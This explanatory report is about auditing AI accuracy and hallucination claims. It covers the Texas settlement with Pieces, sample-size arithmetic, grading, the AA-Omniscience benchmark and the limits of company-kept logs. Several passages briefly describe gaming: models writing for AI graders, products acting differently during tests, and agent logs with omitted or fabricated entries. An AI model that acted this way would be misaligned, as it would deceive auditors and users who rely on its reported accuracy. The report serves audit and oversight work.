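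Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The Texas Attorney General's press release (2024) gives the same number, "<1 per 100,000", but also calls it an "error rate", which is a much stronger claim. A summary with the wrong date for a routine scan contains an error, though probably not a severe one.

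According to the press release, the state's investigation found the figures "likely inaccurate". The settlement didn't establish the true rate. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures, paid no penalty and complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. HIPAA Journal reports that the agreement lasts five years, but that the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

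### How many checks a low error rate needs

Suppose an auditor checks n summaries, chosen at random, and finds no severe errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − r)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the sample supports the claim "below r" at 95% confidence if that chance is 5% or less:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which rearranges to n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r)

For small rates, n is about 3/r. One error in the sample raises the number considerably.

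| Claimed error rate | Checks needed if none is wrong | Checks needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| Below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

"95% confidence" means that a product with an error rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

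Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the total at more than 5.4 million, which would include about 54 severe errors at a rate of 1 in 100,000. But if a reviewer needs ten minutes to compare a summary with the patient's notes, checking 300,000 summaries would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Even an honest company could easily fail, because if the true rate were half the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 would still contain at least one severe error 78% of the time.

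A regulator could refute a false claim with a much smaller sample than the company needs to support a true one. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would contain two or more severe errors only about once in 20,000 tries, so a regulator who found two could reject the claim. A company that has checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors should report that result and claim only that the rate is below 0.1%.

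The arithmetic holds only if the sample is random, one error does not make another more likely, and reviewers grade correctly. If the software misreads one hospital's drug lists, its errors will cluster there, and a sample from other hospitals will miss them. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, a claim of "below 5%" needs 85 clean checks instead of 59. False alarms matter more at very low error rates. Reviewers who wrongly flag one sound summary in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in a sample of 300,000, while the sample would contain only three real errors if the error rate were at the advertised limit. A second reviewer could clear the false alarms but would not find the errors the first reviewer missed, because only flagged summaries would be reread.

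### The steps of an audit

An audit should begin by restating the claim so that evidence can settle it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, does this for a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The restated claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a written policy. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim must specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao does not cover sampling. For a claim about an error rate, the rule must also set the sample size and the number of errors allowed.

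For a hospital assistant, the claim might be that in March fewer than 1% of version 4's answers to nurses' questions about drugs contained an unsupported statement that could harm a patient. "Could harm a patient" needs a definition too. According to HIPAA Journal, Pieces pointed out that the industry had no common classification for the severity of hallucinations.

The auditor must also decide whether to count answers or the claims within them. If 1% of claims are wrong, about 18% of answers with 20 independent claims will contain an error, yet a company could advertise the product as "99% accurate". Ozturk and Aydiner propose judging support for each material claim, because a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. But claims in the same answer tend to go wrong together, so sixty claims from three answers provide less evidence than sixty claims from sixty answers.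 The auditor should therefore draw a random sample of answers and grade the claims in each.

The auditor should draw the sample from real use in the deployment domain and test the product that customers receive. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of open models with the same models run by the testing firm, and 24 scored significantly lower. Hosting companies limit the length of answers, compress models to save money, and sometimes introduce bugs. A developer's published score may therefore not apply to the version a hospital uses. Dangerous questions also need their own sample. If one question in 100 concerns an overdose, a random sample of 300 will contain about three.

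Graders then check each answer against the professional standard as well as the facts. A legal answer passes if the cited case exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The claim that a drug "prevents" strokes fails if the trials justify only "may reduce", even if a later trial shows that the drug works. For a news answer, graders check whether the source and date are included.

At least two graders should mark some of the same answers independently. Suppose each flags 50 answers out of 1,000, but only 20 are the same. They agree on 940 answers, or 94%, but two graders who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance, is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a result that low, the auditor should clarify the instructions and have the answers graded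 again.

An audit should report the error rate together with coverage, the share of questions answered. Suppose one product answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 8 wrong, while another answers 900 and gets 45 wrong. The first has the lower error rate, 2% against 5%. But if declining to answer does neither good nor harm, the second is more useful unless an error does over 12.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

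To check calibration, the auditor groups answers by their stated confidence and counts how many in each band are right. If an assistant writes "probably (55–80%)", between 55% and 80% of those answers should be correct. Each band needs a fair number of answers. Ozturk and Aydiner tested how well their system sorted questions by subject and report 137 correct results out of 150, with a 95% confidence interval of 85.7% to 94.9%. If an assistant had marked those 150 answers "almost certain (95–99%)", the result would be just enough to show overconfidence, but not enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 88% from one of 93%.

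The last step is to test whether behaviour changes with the domain. The auditor can put the yew berry question, with the same evidence, to a quiz assistant and a clinic assistant. Under the scoring rule, the clinic assistant should make fewer plain assertions, while under GRADE's approach both should use the same verb. Since small changes in a prompt can affect how often models decline, the auditor first needs to measure how much the answers vary when only the wording changes. Artificial Analysis includes such a check in its Decision Index, which tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. If rewording alone shifts the rate of hedging by ten points, a ten-point difference between the quiz and the clinic is weak evidence that the domain affects behaviour.

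### AA-Omniscience as an example

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, puts some of these steps into practice. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. Models answer from memory, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The team chose the grading model that agreed best with human graders.

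The main score is

100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers)/all questions

An error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, so L is 1 and the implied assertion threshold is 0.5. That threshold may be reasonable for general knowledge, but it would be far too low for drug doses. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

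Those results differed by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. A hospital that chose a model by its overall score would not have picked the one that did best on health questions. Even the health ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a hospital.

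The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partly correct one or none. Leading models differed widely on it in late 2026. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI has made progress, though, with its rate falling from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the version of the test used in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

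These figures are not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it had fewer occasions to guess than most models.

Which model is best also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The published scores for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and, by the same arithmetic, 22% wrong. The benchmark subtracts one point for each error, which puts Carbon ahead by 54 to 46. If it subtracted less than about half a point, Fable would lead. If it subtracted nine points, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130, far below the zero it would earn by declining every question. Fable might have declined more often if the prompt had stated that penalty, although tests of stated thresholds give little reason to expect that.

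AA-Omniscience counts a reply such as "I don't know, but it could be Goldman" as not attempted, so it doesn't measure whether a model's hedges are calibrated. Its questions are also short and in English, and it doesn't allow web search, which many deployed assistants have.

### When developers know the test

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on the test's questions, so Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the original AA-Omniscience questions. When it launched the new version in October 2026, it reported an average difference of 0.2 points between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. Widespread training on the public questions would probably have produced a larger gap. That month, the firm also announced that private tests or hidden answers now account for 60% of its broader Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

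A developer can exploit the scoring rule even when the questions are secret. A model that declines everything has a hallucination rate of zero, so a buyer who looks only at that figure will reward excessive caution. Measuring coverage exposes this trick, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned to write for the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason to have human experts regrade some answers. The risk is greater with long checklists, such as HealthBench's, than with questions that have a single short answer.

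A product could also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor can guard against this by questioning an assistant through ordinary customer accounts, without warning, and comparing its answers with a sample of those that real users received.

### Records that only the company keeps

To sample real answers, an auditor needs a complete log of them. If only the company keeps that log, the auditor can't confirm from it that nothing is missing. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, all sound. In the other, it gives the same 1,000 answers and one dangerous one, which the company leaves out of the log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. "No dangerous answers" would be false in the second history,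 so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Cryptography doesn't solve the problem. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so the chain can reveal later changes to an entry but not that an entry was never written. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log kept by an agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

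Gaps can also be accidental. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that complete records are hardest to keep when a system is under stress. One solution it discusses is to withhold each decision until the system has safely stored a record of it. A hospital assistant that worked this way would have a record of every answer it gave, but it would stop answering whenever storage failed.

A more general solution is to check the log against a second record kept by somebody else. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may not have sent the fourth, since a person could have used the same account, but the auditor now knows to ask. Pieces' software drafted its summaries inside the hospitals' electronic records, so the hospitals could presumably have drawn their own sample. A public chatbot has no such second record,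 but an auditor could recruit volunteers to share their chats and look for each one in the company's log. A missing chat would show that the log was incomplete, though other chats could be missing even if all the volunteers' chats were there.

Even a complete log may be false or may omit the fact that matters. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) found that a standard format check accepted a decision record in which the claim, the rule applied and the limits of the decision were all blank. A false record would pass every automatic check he tried. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) observes that a log of actions can't show whether a person could have intervened. A hospital's log might show that a doctor opened a summary at 10:02, but not whether she had the time and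 authority to correct it before a nurse acted on it.

### Who could compel an audit

Consumer protection agencies have the most immediate powers, because an unsupported accuracy figure can be deceptive advertising. The Texas law in the Pieces case allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and court orders to stop the conduct, according to Privacy World. The settlement also makes a second case easier to prove. According to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, breaking such an agreement is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to establish one unless the company rebuts it.

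At the national level, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those requests could produce internal test results, but they are not an audit of error rates. The FTC's earlier case against DoNotPay is closer to an audit, because it depended on whether the company had tested its "robot lawyer" against human lawyers.

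The European Union's AI Act requires more before a product reaches customers. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, and their providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. According to Zhao, the rules on logging and human oversight, which belong to the same group of requirements, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The listed uses include tools that help judges research the law, and the regulated products include many medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a tenant's legal question would normally fall outside both categories.

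Professional regulators mostly have power over people rather than software. A state bar can ask a lawyer what she checked before filing a brief, and a medical board can ask a doctor why he relied on a summary, but neither can normally order the software's maker to open its records. Employers of lawyers and doctors can get that access by contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether an auditor of their choosing can obtain it. A hospital could set terms on both points as a condition of purchase, and require the vendor to allow a fresh test after every model change.
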